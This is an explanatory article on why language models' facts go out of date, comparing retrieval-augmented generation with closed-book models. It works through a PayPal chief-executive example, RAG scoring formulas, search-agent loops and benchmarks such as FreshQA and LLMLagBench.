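# Retrieval-augmented generation and closed-book models on facts that change after training

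## Why do a language model's facts go out of date?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by predicting which word is likely to come next. A closed-book model answers factual questions using only what it learned in training. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software first finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. The choice between the two matters most for facts that change, because a model's training data ends at some date and doesn't include later changes.

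Alex Chriss used to be chief executive of PayPal, the American payments company, but Enrique Lores has held the job since 1 March 2026. A model trained on text from Chriss's time in the job may have learned that he runs PayPal, which was true then but is now false.

### How a fact gets into the weights

A model's weights are numbers, usually billions of them, that together determine how it turns input text into a prediction. They start out random. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text.

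Suppose a model's training text includes a few thousand news stories and company profiles containing some version of "PayPal's chief executive, Alex Chriss". Training on each one adjusts the model's weights to make "Alex Chriss" a little more likely as the continuation of "PayPal's chief executive is". After enough of these adjustments, the model completes the phrase correctly and can usually answer the same question in other wordings. An engineer can't correct the fact by editing a single entry for PayPal, because the association is spread over many weights that also take part in other predictions. The facts a model can produce this way are called its parametric memory ("parameters" is another word for weights).

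Training rewards a model for predicting the next word of a document. In an old document that names Alex Chriss as PayPal's CEO, "Chriss" is the correct prediction, and training doesn't record when that fact stops being true.

### The training cutoff

After the developer stops gathering text, finishes training and releases the model, its weights stay fixed. The model answers a question by running the input through these weights, which doesn't change them. A user who types "PayPal has a new chief executive" changes the input for only that conversation, and the next user gets the same model as before.

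A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Developers publish this date. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Fable 5.2, which the company released on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). OpenAI's *Compare models* lists a cutoff of 18 May for the company's most capable model, almost exactly six months before that release.

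Companies keep selling older models alongside new ones. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists January 2026 as both the model's "reliable knowledge cutoff" and its "training data cutoff". OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* gives a cutoff of 16 February 2026 for that small, cheap model, and the company's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a limited preview of it on 26 June.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Lores's start on 1 March 2026 falls |
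|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | after the cutoff |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 16 February 2026 | 26 June 2026 (preview) | after the cutoff, by 13 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 18 May 2026 | 17 November 2026 | before the cutoff |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | 9 November 2026 | before the cutoff |

So each of these models was at least four months out of date on the day it came out. Testing accounts for some of that time. Axios (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, to add safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's cutoff as 30 April, and the rollout began on 3 September. The gap then widens for as long as people use the model. Anthropic has promised not to retire Claude Fable 5 before 9 June 2027, by which time its training data will be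 more than sixteen months old.

As the last column of the table shows, a fact is "post-cutoff" only relative to a particular model. The change from Chriss to Lores came after GPT-5.6 Luna's cutoff. GPT-6.2 Astra's training data could include eleven weeks of text about Lores, along with a much larger amount of older text about Chriss, and only a test can show whether eleven weeks is enough. The stated cutoff is the developer's own summary, and a model's knowledge may become sparse well before that date.

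### How fast a frozen model falls behind

In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) measured how language models go out of date. They trained two copies of the same model on equal amounts of text. One copy was trained only on documents written up to September 2017, while the other's training set also included documents from 2018 and 2019. Both copies then had to predict the same test documents from 2018 and 2019, which were in neither training set.

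The score was perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is in effect choosing between at each step, so lower is better. On a large collection of news articles, the out-of-date copy scored 21.33 and the other scored 18.38, which makes the out-of-date copy about 16% worse. It was 6% worse on a smaller news collection and 8% worse on abstracts of scientific papers. The gap was wider for test months further from the end of training.

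Performance fell fastest on proper nouns and numbers. It also fell faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle topics, which fits the idea that facts about who holds which position are among the first to go out of date. Larger models got worse at the same rate as smaller ones, and a smaller model with newer training data could outperform one 60% larger without it. Lazaridou and colleagues point out that retraining takes a great deal of computation and that the model goes out of date again between rounds.

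Those models had 287 million weights, which is tiny by present standards, so the percentages are out of date. Perplexity also measures more than factual accuracy, since a model can score worse on new slang or new topics in the news without getting any fact wrong. But the underlying cause applies equally to a model released last month, because its weights also stay fixed while the text changes.

### Looking the fact up

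RAG leaves the weights alone and changes what the model has in front of it. Three components do the work.

The index is the searchable store of passages, which might come from a company's internal documents or a large part of the web. The retriever selects the passages in the index that seem most relevant to a question. The generator is the language model, which writes the answer from the question and the selected passages.

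For the PayPal question, the retriever might return a page announcing Lores's appointment, and the generator would then have his name in its input. Keeping the system current means adding pages to the index, which takes far less compute than another round of training. Many current assistants are search-augmented models, in which the model itself calls a search tool, often several times for one question. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, supports web search.

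Text in the input can help an out-of-date model, even though its weights don't change, because the model can copy new words from that text. Lazaridou and colleagues measured this with 287 words that were common in the 2018–2019 test articles but rare or absent in the older training text, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent in the 2018 Skripal poisoning. The first time such a word appeared in an article, the model's perplexity on it was about 695. The second time, perplexity was 76 if the first occurrence was still in the model's input and 2,719 if it was not.

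RAG depends on that copying ability. Repeating "Novichok" in an article that has already mentioned it is fairly easy, though, because, unlike in the PayPal example, the model hasn't learned an older word that it might use instead.

### Changed facts and new events

A post-cutoff fact is one that changed or came into existence after the training cutoff. Changed facts and new facts pose rather different problems.

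COVID-19 is a wholly new event for any model whose training data ends before late 2019, so the model had nothing to learn about it and has no answer of its own. PayPal's chief executive is a changed fact, because the question had an answer before the cutoff and that answer has since been replaced. Lazaridou and colleagues mention another changed fact, whether the United States has ever had a female vice president, to which the right answer was "no" until January 2021. One event can produce both kinds of question. Jacinda Ardern became prime minister of New Zealand in late 2017, just after the DeepMind training text ended. "Ardern" was on the list of newly common words, but "Who is the prime minister of New Zealand?" was an old question whose answer had changed.

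Changed facts are arguably harder for a model than new events. The weights hold nothing specific about a new event, and the name in the question may be unfamiliar, which gives the model some basis for declining to answer, though it may still invent something. When a fact has changed, the weights hold a specific answer that matched almost every training document on the subject. The wording of the question doesn't show that the answer has changed, since "Who is the chief executive of PayPal?" reads the same in February and in August. Putting today's date in the prompt helps only a little, because it shows that time has passed but not which facts have changed.

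RAG has the same difficulty. The model has to use the retrieved answer instead of the one it remembers, and it doesn't always do so, as a commercial model's failure on this PayPal question will show later. Old web pages naming Chriss are also still online, so a retriever can find them. There are no outdated pages about a new event, at least at first.

The claim that changed facts are harder rests on reasoning about how the models work, and the DeepMind results can't settle it. Newly common words were by far the worst predicted, with a perplexity of about 110 against 22 for all words, but perplexity depends only on the probability the model gave to the word that actually appeared. If a model gives the right name a probability of 1% on each of two questions, it gets the same score on both, even if it spreads the other 99% thinly over hundreds of names on the first and puts 95% on "Chriss" on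 the second. Its answer to the first would vary from one attempt to the next, which is at least a sign of trouble, while it would answer "Chriss" to the second nearly every time. A direct test would ask the same model about both new and changed facts and compare the errors.

### Four ways an answer can turn out

Changed facts do have one advantage for researchers, which is that the likely wrong answer is known beforehand. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, made use of this. They collected 225 facts that changed after the models' cutoffs, including footballers' clubs, companies' quarterly revenue, clauses on drug labels and whether a person was still alive, and recorded an outdated and a current value for each. To keep out changes the models might have read about in advance, they dropped anything that took effect on or before 16 February 2026 or that was announced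 before 1 February. (That leaves a small hole, since a change announced in the first half of February and effective in March would pass.)

An answer to such a question can go one of four ways. Take "Who is the chief executive of PayPal?", asked in August 2026:

- Correct: the answer is Enrique Lores.
- Stale: the answer is Alex Chriss, which was once right and no longer is.
- Otherwise wrong: the answer is somebody else, perhaps the head of another payments company or a person who does not exist.
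- Abstained: the model declines to name anyone, for instance because it cannot confirm who holds the post.

An answer that names a chief executive from before Chriss is also outdated, because it was once correct, but a test that records only one outdated value would count it as some other kind of error.

Stale answers are worth separating from other wrong answers because they have different causes. The answer "Chriss" suggests that the model relied on parametric memory or an outdated document, whereas a random name suggests that it found nothing useful and guessed. A stale answer is also harder for a reader to catch, since a quick search may turn up an old page that agrees with it.

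Abstentions complicate the arithmetic. Walters and colleagues leave them out when they compute accuracy:

accuracy = correct ÷ (correct + stale + otherwise wrong)

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. It answers 40 correctly, gives 30 stale answers and 10 other wrong ones, and abstains on 20. Its accuracy on the 80 questions it answered is 50%. A second model that never abstains and answers 45 correctly has an accuracy of only 45%, even though it got more questions right. Both figures are correct, but comparing them without the abstention rates would be a mistake.

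The form of the question also matters. Walters and colleagues ask models to judge ready-made claims, such as the outdated "Alex Chriss is the CEO of PayPal", and a model gives a stale answer if it calls such a claim "accurate". They pair each outdated claim with an up-to-date version, because otherwise a model that rejected every claim would appear well informed. Most of their prompts end by requiring a fixed answer line, usually with "cannot verify" as an option. In a test on GPT-5.6 Luna without search, requiring that line reduced the model's endorsement of false claims by 17.5 percentage points compared with free prose.

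## How does retrieval-augmented generation produce an answer?

When a RAG system is asked the PayPal question, it may find some pages that name Chriss and others that name Lores, while its generator's weights already favour Chriss. The answer depends on how the system combines the pages and the weights. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020) introduced the name RAG and expressed this combination as a formula, so the system it describes is the easiest to follow from question to answer, although today's assistants have replaced most of its parts.

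### Turning Wikipedia into an index

Lewis and colleagues divided the English Wikipedia of December 2018 into 21 million passages by cutting every article into consecutive blocks of 100 words. They took this method, and the retriever itself, from *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020). Karpukhin's team put the article's title in front of each block, so that a block from the middle of an article still names its subject. The team also removed tables, lists and infoboxes (the panels of key facts beside an article's opening). Readers usually find a company's chief executive in the infobox, so an index made this way contains that name only if the prose mentions it too.

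A neural network called the passage encoder converts every passage into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers. A second network, the question encoder, does the same for questions. Both start as copies of BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, and each has 110 million weights. The system scores a passage by the inner product of the two vectors, which it computes by multiplying each number in one vector by the number in the same position in the other and adding the products. If a question had the vector (1, 2), a passage with the vector (3, 1) would score 1×3 + 2×1 = 5 and a passage with the vector (0, 1) would score 2, so the first would rank higher.

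The encoders give relevant passages high scores only because Karpukhin and colleagues trained them to. They collected questions, each paired with a passage that answers it, and processed them in batches of 128. For each question, training raised the score of its own passage relative to the other questions' passages in the batch, and relative to decoys that shared many words with a question but lacked the answer. The trained encoders can match a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* to a passage that uses the word "villain", which a keyword search would probably miss. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the encoders' top 20 passages included one with the answer 78.4% of the time, compared with 59.1% for BM25, the standard keyword-ranking formula. BM25 did better than the encoders on SQuAD, where people wrote the questions while looking at the passage and tended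 to reuse its words.

This training does not take dates into account. The question "Who is the chief executive of PayPal?" should therefore match a 2024 article about as well as a 2026 announcement, since both discuss who runs PayPal.

The encoders also process the question and the passage separately. A network that read them together could judge relevance better, but it would have to run once for each of the 21 million passages every time a question arrived. With separate encoders, the system computes all the passage vectors once, in advance, and then computes only one new vector per question. The vectors for all of Wikipedia took up about 100 GB of ordinary computer memory, or 36 GB after compression.

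### Choosing passages

The system looks for the K passages whose vectors have the highest inner products with the question's vector. Comparing the question's vector with all 21 million passage vectors would be slow, so Lewis and colleagues used an approximate search method in FAISS, an open-source search library. This method examines only a fraction of the vectors and may occasionally miss a good passage.

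The system then turns the scores into weights that add up to one by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total. For example, scores of 2.0, 1.49 and 1.08 become weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The weight of a passage z for a question x is written p(z | x), and the formulas use it as the probability that z is the right passage to use.

### Two ways of combining what the passages contain

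The generator is BART, a language model from Facebook with about 400 million weights. The system joins the text of one passage to the question and gives the result to BART, which outputs probabilities for the answer. The system does this separately for each passage, so with five passages BART runs five times and produces five sets of probabilities.

There are two versions of the system, and they differ in when they merge these sets. In RAG-Sequence, the probability of an answer y, made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, is:

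P(y | x) ≈ Σⱼ [ p(zⱼ | x) × Πᵢ p(yᵢ | x, zⱼ, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) ]

The part after Πᵢ is the probability BART gives each token of the answer, given passage zⱼ and the earlier tokens. Multiplying these together gives the probability of the whole answer given that passage. The system multiplies this by the passage's weight and adds up the results. The sign is ≈ because the sum covers only the K retrieved passages, not all of Wikipedia.

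RAG-Token swaps the order of the two operations:

P(y | x) ≈ Πᵢ Σⱼ [ p(zⱼ | x) × p(yᵢ | x, zⱼ, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) ]

Here the system averages over the passages at every token, and then multiplies the averages.

Suppose two passages each have a weight of 0.5, and the answer has two tokens. BART assigns each token a probability of 0.9 with the first passage as input and 0.1 with the second.

- RAG-Sequence: 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.9) + 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.405 + 0.005 = 0.41
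- RAG-Token: (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

RAG-Sequence gives the higher probability because one passage supports the entire answer, and the formula multiplies that passage's two 0.9s together before averaging across passages. If each passage supported half of the answer, with probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), RAG-Sequence would fall to 0.09 and RAG-Token would stay at 0.25. So RAG-Token suits answers that draw on several passages.

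Lewis and colleagues found an example of this when they had the system write a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway. One passage mentioned *A Farewell to Arms* and another *The Sun Also Rises*. RAG-Token's output named both books, and each passage had the most influence where the title it mentioned began. After the first token of a title, the passages mattered about equally. BART on its own could finish the title when given the words "The Sun", so the retrieved passage prompted the title and parametric memory completed it.

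The choice between RAG-Sequence and RAG-Token makes little difference for short factual answers. On Natural Questions, 44.5% of RAG-Sequence's answers exactly matched an accepted answer, compared with 44.1% of RAG-Token's. The two formulas are identical for a one-token answer.

Both formulas score an existing answer, so the system also needs a way to generate candidates. RAG-Token can write one token at a time like any language model, because its averaged probabilities are themselves next-token probabilities. RAG-Sequence can't, because its weights apply to complete answers, so it writes candidate answers separately for each passage and pools them. "Thorough Decoding" then scores every candidate against every passage. "Fast Decoding" skips the passages that didn't produce a candidate and counts its probability under them as zero. The team used the thorough method for short answers, with 50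 passages per question, and the fast one for longer text.

### The PayPal question, worked through

This example uses invented numbers to show how RAG-Sequence answers "Who is the chief executive of PayPal?" Suppose the generator finished training while Chriss held the job, and the retriever returns three passages: an old article naming Chriss, the announcement of Lores's appointment, and a company profile that describes PayPal's business without naming anyone.

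| Passage | Weight | Probability of "Alex Chriss" | Probability of "Enrique Lores" | Adds to Chriss | Adds to Lores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old article | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.025 |
| Announcement | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.255 |
| Profile | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Total | 1.0 | | | 0.60 | 0.29 |

The system answers "Alex Chriss", by 0.60 to 0.29, even though it retrieved the correct answer and BART had no trouble reading it.

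Most of the old name's total, 0.45, comes from the old article. Suppose someone deletes that article from the index and the retriever returns only the other two passages. Their weights of 0.3 and 0.2 no longer add up to one, so the system rescales them to 0.6 and 0.4:

- Chriss: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.06 + 0.24 = 0.30
- Lores: 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.51 + 0.02 = 0.53

Lores is now the most probable answer, but Chriss still has a probability of 0.30, and 0.24 of that comes from the profile, which doesn't contain his name. The passage had no name to copy, so the generator relied on parametric memory. A stale answer can therefore come from an outdated document, or from the model's own weights when an accurate document lacks the needed information.

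The second route is hard to close off because it's often useful. On Natural Questions items where none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, the system of Lewis and colleagues still got 11.8% right, while a system that can only copy from its passages would score zero. They counted this as an advantage, which it is for facts that don't change.

Better ranking helps less than one might expect. If the retriever had ranked the announcement first, with a weight of 0.5, and the old article second, with 0.3, Lores would win by only 0.45 to 0.44, because the old article and the profile together would nearly offset the correct announcement.

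One possible remedy is to let the retriever return an empty passage when it finds nothing useful, so that the system at least distinguishes between answers from memory and answers based on text. Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020) included such a "null document" in *REALM*, a Google retrieval system that slightly predates RAG. Lewis and colleagues tried three versions of it, found no improvement and left it out. Their tests didn't focus on changed facts, so they offer little evidence on whether it would help with stale answers.

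### Training, and what the frozen encoder means for updates

RAG trains on questions and answers, without labels showing which passage is right for each question. The training program uses the formulas above to compute P(y | x) for the recorded answer, then adjusts the model's weights to raise it. This trains the retriever as well as the generator, since giving a helpful passage more weight also raises the probability of the answer.

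Guu and colleagues worked out how strongly training pushes the score of each passage up or down. Their system sums over passages in the same way as RAG-Sequence, so the result carries over:

r(z) = [ p(y | x, z) ÷ p(y | x) − 1 ] × p(z | x)

The first probability is the probability of the recorded answer given passage z, and the second is the weighted average of that probability over all the retrieved passages. A passage that makes the recorded answer more likely than this average gets a higher score next time.

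If the training data for the three PayPal passages records "Alex Chriss" as the answer, as a dataset compiled in his time would, the average is 0.60. The old article gets a push of (0.9 ÷ 0.6 − 1) × 0.5 = +0.25, the announcement gets −0.25, and the profile gets zero because its 0.6 is exactly average. Old answers in the training data thus push the retriever towards old passages. With "Enrique Lores" as the recorded answer, the pushes would be about −0.41 for the old article, +0.58 for the announcement and −0.17 for the profile. It is hard to say how far a push on one question carries over to others.

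This training improved retrieval overall. On the Natural Questions development set (the part researchers use for checks along the way), RAG-Sequence scored 44.0 with a trained question encoder, 41.2 with the retriever left unchanged, and 31.8 with BM25 in place of the retriever. But the process can fail on some tasks, such as story writing, where the retriever ended up returning the same documents whatever the input and the generator learned to ignore them.

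During training, Lewis and colleagues adjusted BART and the question encoder but kept the passage encoder frozen. Changing it would have changed every passage's vector, so they would have had to recompute 21 million vectors repeatedly. Guu and colleagues trained their passage encoder too, and rebuilt the index about every 500 training steps. When they rebuilt it 30 times less often, their system's score on Natural Questions fell from 38.2 to 28.7, because the stored vectors no longer matched the updated encoders.

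Because the passage encoder is frozen, the system is easy to keep up to date. When PayPal appoints a new chief executive, the operator runs the announcement through the encoder and adds its vectors to the index. The other 21 million vectors stay valid. To remove an old article, the operator deletes its entries. Lewis and colleagues replaced the whole index with one made from an older copy of Wikipedia, without retraining anything.

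The update doesn't change BART's weights, which still make the old name more likely. This is how the profile in the example could produce "Chriss". The passage encoder also has its own training cutoff, so it may handle passages about unfamiliar names or products poorly. Replacing it with a newer encoder means computing a vector for every passage again.

### Putting the passages together

The 2020 design processes the old article and the announcement separately, then adds up the probabilities each one produces. It therefore can't take into account that the announcement is dated two years later, or that it describes the successor to the man in the article.

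*Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering* (Izacard and Grave, 2020) took a step towards fixing this with a model called Fusion-in-Decoder. Generators of this kind have an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. Fusion-in-Decoder encodes each passage separately, together with the question, and the decoder draws on all the encoded passages at once as it writes. Separate encoding makes processing time grow in proportion to the number of passages rather than its square. The model could use 100 passages and scored 51.4 on Natural Questions, compared with RAG's 44.5. Its performance improved by about 3.5% between 10 and 100 passages, whereas RAG-Token's had peaked at 10.

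In Fusion-in-Decoder, the retriever selects passages for the generator, which determines how much each one affects the answer. The output formula has no passage weights.

Most current systems place the retrieved passages one after another in a single long prompt, along with the question. A general-purpose model such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which was not trained jointly with the retriever, then generates the answer. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) lists the usual stages as chunking (cutting documents into passages), embedding (turning them into vectors), ranking or reranking, and generation.

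Reranking recovers some of the accuracy lost by encoding questions and passages separately. A reranker improves the order of the retriever's candidates. The one in *Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026) reads the question and one candidate together and outputs a relevance score for that pair. Doing this for 21 million passages would be far too slow, but it is practical for the few dozen or few hundred that a first search returns.

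In a long prompt, the generator can compare the old article with the announcement directly, so a model that takes account of the dates could answer "Lores" even if the old article ranked first. However, a long prompt has no equivalent of the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each passage's influence depends on computation inside a very large network, so nobody can work out the answer from a table any more.

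Retrieved passages that don't help can also lower accuracy. *MuninAI (2026)* describes a research assistant that at first put the top five documents before every question. Both language models its developers tried were less accurate with these documents than without them. The documents steered the models towards passages that lacked the answer and made them less likely to attempt an answer from parametric memory. The developers replaced the fixed list with a loop in which the model chooses what to retrieve, how much to retrieve, and when to stop.

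### A search tool in a loop

The second big change since 2020 is that the generator in a search-augmented model writes the queries, and it can write a new one after reading the results of the last. In the original system, the retriever runs once, on the user's question, before the generator produces anything.

Lin and colleagues define agents as "simply models using tools in loops". The program that runs the loop is called the harness. It passes text to the model, carries out the searches the model requests and returns the results. *Search, Do not Guess (2026)* gives the loop as a short algorithm:

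1. The harness starts a record containing only the user's question.
2. The model receives the record and writes some text.
3. If the text contains a search query, the harness runs the search and adds both the query and its results to the record.
4. If the text contains a final answer, the loop ends.
5. If it contains neither, the harness adds the text to the record as reasoning and returns to step 2.

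A limit on the number of rounds stops the model from searching forever.

In a good run on the PayPal question, the model might first search "PayPal CEO" and find an old interview with Chriss alongside a headline about a change of leadership. It could then search "Enrique Lores PayPal appointed", open the company's announcement and answer from it. The 2020 system could not make that second search because its only query was the user's question.

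The big companies' tools work in much the same way. OpenAI's documentation for its web search tool describes three actions: running a search, opening a page, and finding text within a page. The model can choose whether to search. Anthropic's *Web search tool* suggests that a question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches, and that research comparing several things can take ten or more. Each result includes the page's title, address and date of last update, information that the passages of 2020 lacked. In newer versions, the model can also write a short program that filters the results before they enter its input. A separate tool, described in Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, retrieves the full text of a page, but only from addresses that the user has supplied or that an earlier search or fetch has returned.

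The older pattern is still available as a faster option. Microsoft's documentation describes a mode that sends the user's query straight to the search tool, without planning, and bases the answer on the top-ranked sources. A search loop can also use an older retrieval method. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini (2026)* connects a search agent to a plain BM25 keyword index. A loop may make this more practical than it was in 2020, because a model whose first search terms find nothing can try others.

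Some models search many times before answering. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 830 difficult questions, using a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Each search returned five results, with up to 512 tokens from each, and a second tool opened the full document. The median number of searches per question ranged from 14 to 33, depending on the model, but the median number of documents opened was only one to three. The most accurate model, GLM 5.1, got 74.1% right with the fewest searches, while the least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, got 38.0% right with the most. Accuracy rose with the share of the relevant evidence that a model's searches found, and runs that ended in a correct answer had usually found their evidence early. The questions required piecing together clues from several documents,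 so a question about one company's chief executive should need much less work.

### Answering from the search results page

Much of what these models read is snippets, the short extracts in a list of search results. Reading snippets takes little compute and is often enough, but an answer can then rest on a sentence or two from a page the model never opened.

In August 2026, Walters and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna the date and asked whether the claim "Alex Chriss is the CEO of PayPal" was accurate. Luna ran one search, "site:paypal.com Alex Chriss CEO PayPal leadership", which returned 18 results. It opened none of them and replied that the claim was accurate, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own website, although Lores had been CEO for five months.

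The query may have been part of the problem. It repeats the name from the claim, which would tend to favor pages about Chriss, and it limits the search to one site. A neutral query such as "PayPal CEO August 2026" might have returned different results. So a model that writes its own queries can also get a stale answer by steering the search towards old pages.

Luna answered from snippets alone in 53.6% of the cases where it searched. Walters and colleagues then gave Luna and several freely downloadable models the same ten search results for each question, along with tools to search them, open pages and find text. Luna's share fell to 9.9%, and the share across all the models ranged from 2.6% for gpt-oss-120b to 76.0% for the small model qwen3-8b. So how much a model reads depends on the model, the search tool and the harness around it.

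Opening the page doesn't guarantee current text either, because a search service may return a stored copy. *Fetch, Read, Reuse (2026)* tested this by asking services to quote words from web pages that change, then asking again 20 minutes later, when a service could still have its copy from the first request. The researchers compared the answers with their own downloads and used control questions to measure how often each service misquoted a page for other reasons. Anthropic's service gave old text for 20 pages, against 3 misses on the control questions, which is strong evidence that it reused copies. The figures were 12 and 4 for xAI, 17 and 13 for Google, and 10 and 9 for OpenAI, and these differences are too small to show whether those services did the same. A copy that is 20 minutes old wouldn't affect the PayPal question, but it could give the wrong score during a football match. Developers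 who use OpenAI's tool can also turn off live access, so that the model works only from stored pages.

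## What does a model without retrieval say when a fact has changed?

Making a closed-book model larger gives it room for more facts, which helps a lot with questions whose answers stay the same but very little with questions whose answers have changed.

### Larger models store more facts

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, named the task closed-book question answering, after exams taken without notes. They further trained T5, a Google model that had learned by filling in gaps in web text, on questions paired with answers, without any supporting documents.

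T5's score on Natural Questions rose with model size, from 25.9% with 220 million weights to 28.5% with 770 million, 30.4% with 3 billion and 32.6% with 11 billion. Further training on filling in missing names and dates in Wikipedia sentences raised the largest model's score to 34.8%. The original RAG system scored 44.5% in the same year with a generator of about 400 million weights, so storing facts in the weights was an inefficient way to answer questions.

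The team also read 150 answers that the scoring program had marked wrong and found that only 62% were actually wrong. Another 17 of the 150 were responses to questions whose correct answer depends on when they are asked, such as "who is the secretary of state for northern ireland". The answer key had Karen Bradley, but T5 gave James Brokenshire, whom Bradley had replaced in January 2018.

T5's score can't show whether the model missed a question because the answer wasn't in its training text or because it didn't retain it. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) separated the two cases in *NanoKnow* by using nanochat, a family of small models whose training text is public. They searched its 97 million documents for the answer to each question and used a language model to remove chance matches, such as "Paris" as the title of a song. They found the answers to 66.2% of the Natural Questions items. On those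 items, models with 561 million weights got under 1% right, models with 1.9 billion about 20%, and models with 2.2 billion about 25%. On the items whose answers the search hadn't found, a model with 1.9 billion weights got 0.8% right.

In the two larger models, accuracy was also more than twice as high for answers that appeared in more than 50 documents as for those that appeared in at most five.

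This is why larger models still go out of date. A post-cutoff fact appears in no training documents, so extra weights can't store it. They may even help the model store the old value more firmly. Consistent with this, Lazaridou and colleagues found that larger models fell behind as fast as smaller ones. In *OKBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked models of many sizes 2,350 multiple-choice questions about the news of 22 March 2025 and saw a large drop in accuracy.

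### FreshQA: a snapshot from April 2023

Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) built the best-known test of this problem, FreshQA, in *FreshLLMs*. Researchers and freelancers wrote its 600 questions, 500 of which form the test set. The team sorted the questions by how often the answer changes. Slow-changing answers typically change over several years, and fast-changing ones within a year or less. False-premise questions, a separate category, assume something untrue that the model has to point out.

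The last two columns give the share of correct answers from two OpenAI models without search.

| Type | Example | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never-changing | What breed of dog was Queen Elizabeth II famous for keeping? | 58.7% | 64.3% |
| Slow-changing | How many vehicle models does Tesla offer? | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Fast-changing | Which game won the Spiel des Jahres award most recently? | 4.0% | 12.0% |
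| False-premise | In which round did Novak Djokovic lose at the 2022 Australian Open? | 25.8% | 33.9% |

(Djokovic didn't play in that tournament, because of his vaccination status.)

Vu and colleagues ran every model on 26 April 2023 and judged the answers by hand. Relaxed scoring required only the main answer to be right, while strict scoring, which the table uses, required every claim in the response to be true and current. Accuracy over the whole test ranged from 0.8% to 32.0% under strict scoring and from 0.8% to 46.4% under relaxed scoring. The models ranged from 770 million to 540 billion weights, but larger models were not reliably more accurate on fast-changing questions. GPT-4 scored at most 15% on those questions under either scoring method.

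The strict scores partly reflect how models phrase their answers. One response correctly said that the United Nations has 193 members, but it lost the point because it opened with "As of my knowledge cutoff date in September 2021", so a reader couldn't tell whether the number was still current. GPT-4 and ChatGPT often wrote this way, which probably helps explain why GPT-4 did worse on slow-changing questions than on fast-changing ones.

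GPT-4 declined to answer 60% of the fast-changing questions and ChatGPT 16%, although OpenAI stated the same cutoff for both. So how often a model declines seems to depend heavily on how its developer trained it to respond, as well as on what it has stored. These models are long out of date, and scores on the same test were far higher with search results in the prompt. But the gap in scores between questions whose answers never change and those whose answers do is the clearest early measurement of what a closed-book model lacks.

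### The stated cutoff and the measured one

Vu and colleagues also noticed that ChatGPT could answer questions about Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, five months after its stated cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives some reasons for this. A stated cutoff may cover only pretraining, the main stage of training on bulk text, while the examples of preferred answers that developers add afterwards contain newer facts. The system prompt, which contains instructions that the developer places before the user's text, can also reveal newer facts. A model's knowledge may therefore extend a few months past the stated date.

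A model's knowledge can also thin out long before its training cutoff. *Dated Data* (2024) traces this to the web crawls that supply most training text. A new crawl contains much old material, including several versions of the same Wikipedia article. Deduplication filters miss many of these versions because their wording differs slightly.

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, estimate a model's real cutoff from its answers. They gathered about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model write some 8,400 questions from them, and selected 1,713 of these by hand, about seven for each week. A typical question asks who died in a shooting outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. They prompt the model to write "I don't know" if it doesn't know. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 2 against the correct one.

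The scores then go in date order into an algorithm called PELT, which looks for dates where the average shifts. It picks the set of breaks that minimises a cost, commonly of this form:

cost = Σ (score − average score of its stretch)² + penalty × number of breaks

Suppose eight questions score 2, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1. As one stretch, they average 1, and the squared differences from that average add up to 6. With a break after the fourth question, the averages are 1.75 and 0.25, and the squared differences add up to 1.5. The break lowers the sum by 4.5, so it is worth making if the penalty is below 4.5. Without a penalty, the algorithm would put a break almost everywhere.

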